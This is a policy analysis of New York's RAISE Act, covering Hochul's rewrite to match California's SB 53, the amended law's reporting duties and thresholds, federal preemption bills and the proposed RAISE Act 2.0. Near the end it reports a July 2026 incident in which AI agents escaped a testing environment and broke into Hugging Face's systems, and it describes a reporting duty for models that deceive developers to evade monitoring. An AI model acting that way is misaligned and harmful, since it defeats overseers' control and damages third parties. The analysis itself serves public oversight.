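| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing any AI model | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Sponsors turned the frontier part into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date in the sponsors' summary | Similar duties, plus emergency federal orders against dangerous models | No House floor vote by mid-September |

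The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as the three state laws targeted by the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. But it describes a ban on "new substantive obligations", so it is somewhat unclear how the clause would treat duties that states already enforce.

Federal control might not mean lighter rules. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation would reach the passed bill's $10 million maximum for a first offense after ten days, and its $30 million maximum for later offenses after 30. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

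LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

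### How the predictions have held up

Frazier feared "50 states' worth of conflicting and even contradictory expectations". A year later, three states had passed frontier safety laws, and New York had agreed to model its version on California's. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and only Illinois requires audits. These differences complicate compliance, but a developer that follows the strictest version of each rule can obey all three laws with one model. Salib's prediction that states would copy one another has been more accurate so far, although a few more rules like the Illinois audit would weaken it.

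Frazier also wrote that a centralized federal approach was "gaining momentum on the Hill". Four weeks later the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. His claim was more accurate over the following year, when members of both parties proposed a federal standard that included real duties.

Salib doubted that anyone would soon offer a federal safety law, but Obernolte and Trahan published a proposal within a year. He has been right, however, about the downside of waiting for one. If New York had left the matter to Congress in June 2025, its residents would still have had no binding law of this kind from either government 18 months later. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterm elections have improved the prospects of a federal standard but will not end the patchwork. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible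 Approach*, expects the new Congress to want heavier regulation than Trump does, so any bill could also face a veto.

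## What did Governor Hochul decide, and did the law meet the objections?

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the Legislature agreed to replace its text with a version of California's SB 53. The amended law met most of the May 2025 letter's objections about cost and legal risk. It did not follow the letter's broader advice to police harmful uses of AI instead of regulating developers.

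### The campaign for a veto

NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, which had both signed the May letter, asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber told her that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

Other opponents spent more visibly. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supports, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One contract was for "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to champion "responsible AI". The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google ads against the RAISE Act, and those ads appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads supplied a form letter to send to the governor. The lobbying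 contracts and some of the ads also covered other New York bills, so the amount spent on the RAISE Act alone is uncertain.

Bores told Transformer that he had shown leading AI companies a draft about a year earlier and that some had offered detailed comments. He said California venture capital groups had declined to suggest edits and then paid for much of the campaign against the bill.

In December, Leading the Future began running an ad against Bores, who was by then a candidate for Congress. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund this super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quoted an unnamed source whose "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared Hochul. But Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson said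 donations had no effect on her decisions. One person's gut reaction is weak evidence of her motive, especially as Hochul had a simpler reason to prefer SB 53, since another large Democratic state had just adopted it.

### Hochul's draft and the bargain

On 9 December, the day the bill reached her, Hochul sent lawmakers a draft that replaced its whole text with that of California's SB 53, almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies and startups had been urging her to follow California more closely. The draft went further than some of the industry wanted. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording.

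California legislators had already made similar compromises on SB 53. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm, and gave lighter duties to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Hochul's draft therefore brought California's concessions to New York. It would have added little protection, because the large developers already owed the same duties in California. The main difference would have been that a second attorney general could enforce them.

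City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the two sides first appeared to reach a stalemate, but lawmakers then won several changes. Developers would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and would have to report incidents they reasonably believed had occurred. Their plans would have to describe "in detail" how they handled risks, and a new state office would oversee the law. The sponsors failed to restore the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models or the test based on computing costs.

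In her approval message, Hochul gave vagueness as the reason for the rewrite. She wrote that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). Frazier had made much the same complaint in June. Reason Foundation had objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. Hochul could have met that concern by defining unreasonable risk. Removing the ban went well beyond what her reason required, and so did the rest of the rewrite, which she described as "certain clarifications" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

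Hochul gave a second reason in her press release, that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. This explains the rewrite better than the first. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing for the same reason, as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". The sponsors also claimed victory, with Gounardes calling the law the strongest in the country and Bores saying it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

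The Legislature passed the agreed chapter amendment, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment moved the law's starting date to 1 January 2027. The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after the December signing, so it seems to have technically been in force for eight days.

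Transformer, Axios and City & State do not mention Chilson or the Abundance Institute in their accounts, so they offer no evidence that either influenced the outcome. Their reporters concentrated on the negotiators and the biggest spenders, so private contact remains possible, but the terms of the deal suggest other influences. The AI companies wanted New York to copy SB 53, and Hochul did so, whereas the letter Chilson signed had recommended a different kind of law. The Institute's nearest thing to a response to the signing is the January 2026 letter to Congress on federal preemption, which did not mention New York.

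### What the amended law requires

The amended law uses California's vocabulary. "Catastrophic risk" replaces critical harm, and a "frontier AI framework" replaces the safety and security protocol.

| | Passed bill | SB 53 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
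| Harm threshold | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | No |
| Published plan | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Frontier AI framework |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
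| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus an office in the Department of Financial Services |

The amended law has a lower harm threshold than the passed bill but attaches weaker requirements to it. The bill's definition of critical harm helped decide whether a company could deploy a model at all, while the amended law's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a company has to assess, publish and report.

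The ban on unsafe release partly survives, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, releasing one would be a violation. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

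The 72-hour reporting deadline, one of the sponsors' main gains, applies to fewer events than it did in the passed bill. Under the text from the New York State Senate, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The passed bill required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law requires a report even if no one has been harmed in only one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. For most other failures, the state would learn of the problem too late for the report to serve as a warning.

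Regular reports on internal use make up for some of this. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the state office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. These reports matter because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it to the public.

Smaller companies that train a frontier model have lighter duties. They must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalties in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) apply only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller company that ignored its duties.

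New York also added a registration requirement. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's contacts and major owners, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The New York State Senate text sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company with this duty. The $1 million maximum for a first violation of the main duties is at most 0.2 percent of revenue. Bad publicity or a court case will probably deter companies of this size more than the fines will.

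California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and lets them sue over retaliation, as Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* explains. New York's amended law has no whistleblower section, so it is weaker on this point.

### How the May 2025 objections fared

Lawmakers had already dealt with some of the letter's objections in June 2025, before Hochul's rewrite.

| Objection | Result | What changed |
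|---|---|---|
| Yearly audits and review before release | Partly met | Lawmakers dropped audits in 2025 and the deployment ban in 2026, but developers must register and publish a report with each new model |
| Burden on new developers | Met | Companies with revenue of $500 million or less have only the lighter duties |
| Responsibility for other people's misuse | Met | Penalties are for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken plans |
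| Fines tied to spending and headcount | Met | The 2025 changes set fixed maximums, and the 2026 rewrite cut them by nine-tenths |
| No demonstrated benefit | Rejected | The Legislature gave a rationale but no estimate of benefits or costs |
| Exemption for Empire AI | Rejected | The amended law exempts Empire AI by name |
| Regulation of developers outside New York | Partly met | The law still covers any frontier model offered in the state, but its rules now largely match California's |
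| Risk that companies withhold products from New York | Partly met | The deployment ban is gone, but offering a model in New York still brings duties |
| Preference for rules on misuse | Rejected | The law still regulates developers |

The rewrite gave opponents more on new developers than their objection justified. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A company could raise billions of dollars, train a very capable model and still avoid the main duties because it had nothing to sell yet. Transformer gave AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as a likely example, and City & State noted that the revenue test could also miss Chinese developers.

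Oddly, the signatories complained in May 2025 about an Empire AI exemption that the bill did not contain, and the Legislature then wrote one into the law. The amended law also limits the university exemption to institutions in New York. A court might see that as favoring local institutions, which the dormant Commerce Clause is meant to prevent, although few universities could afford to train a model this large.

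The Legislature's rationale fits the amended law better than the bill originally passed. According to the Legislature's findings, leading developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but it does not answer the signatories' question about benefits. The state office must publish a yearly report on incidents from 2028, which may eventually provide some evidence.

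The amendments did more to address the objection about New York's influence over other states than any other objection. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that closer alignment with California's law may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Dropping the ban also removed the provision most likely to change a model for users elsewhere. Frazier's strongest argument, that one state could decide what everyone's model may do, is therefore weak when applied to the amended law.

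### Which models the threshold covers

The amended law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a laboratory learned to build an equally capable model with fewer operations, that model would not count as a frontier model under New York law.

Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the state's total includes the original training run and later work such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A company that left some of this work out of its own figures could exceed the threshold without realizing it.

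The duties apply only to a company's frontier models. Even a large frontier developer could release a new model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing the report that New York requires for frontier models.

Hochul's rewrite only partly explains why the law misses models trained below its computing threshold. The passed bill used the same threshold and added a minimum cost, so it would usually have missed them too. But it did cover some distilled models that the amended law does not. Suppose a laboratory trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distilled it into one that took 3 × 10^25. At 10^18 operations per dollar, the smaller model would cost $30 million. The passed bill would have covered both models, while the amended law covers only the larger one. The state office can recommend changes to the law in its yearly reports, but the text does not expressly allow it to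 change the threshold itself.

### Preparing for January 2027

The new oversight body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". By mid-November DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

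On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit will also work on privacy, online scams and the state's chatbot laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). A specialist unit partly answers Frazier's worry about a short-staffed attorney general, but its other responsibilities may limit its time for frontier models.

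In late October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill that would go further, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop, it would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, so it would also cover well-funded companies that have no products yet. State-licensed examiners would assess developers' safety practices. Developers would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated, and report any significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours.

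Ben Snyder of Encode told StateScoop that regulators now depend largely on what companies choose to disclose and on employees who risk their careers to speak out. He also pointed to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped an internal testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators had only a few days and limited access to company information. The incident is a good argument for independent examiners. It also shows the gap in the amended law's reporting rules, since a break-in that injured nobody would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived their developer.

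The proposal would bring back much of what opponents had defeated, including outside audits and a way to keep a dangerous model off the New York market, this time through a court order. It would also let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research. The case for federal control is strongest on this point, because a limit on training in New York's law could delay or weaken a model for users in every state. New York would be less isolated on audits, since Illinois already requires them and Governor Newsom in September ordered California officials to speed up a system for independent audits of AI models. New York's two-year legislative session ends when 2026 does, so unless the bill passes in December, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
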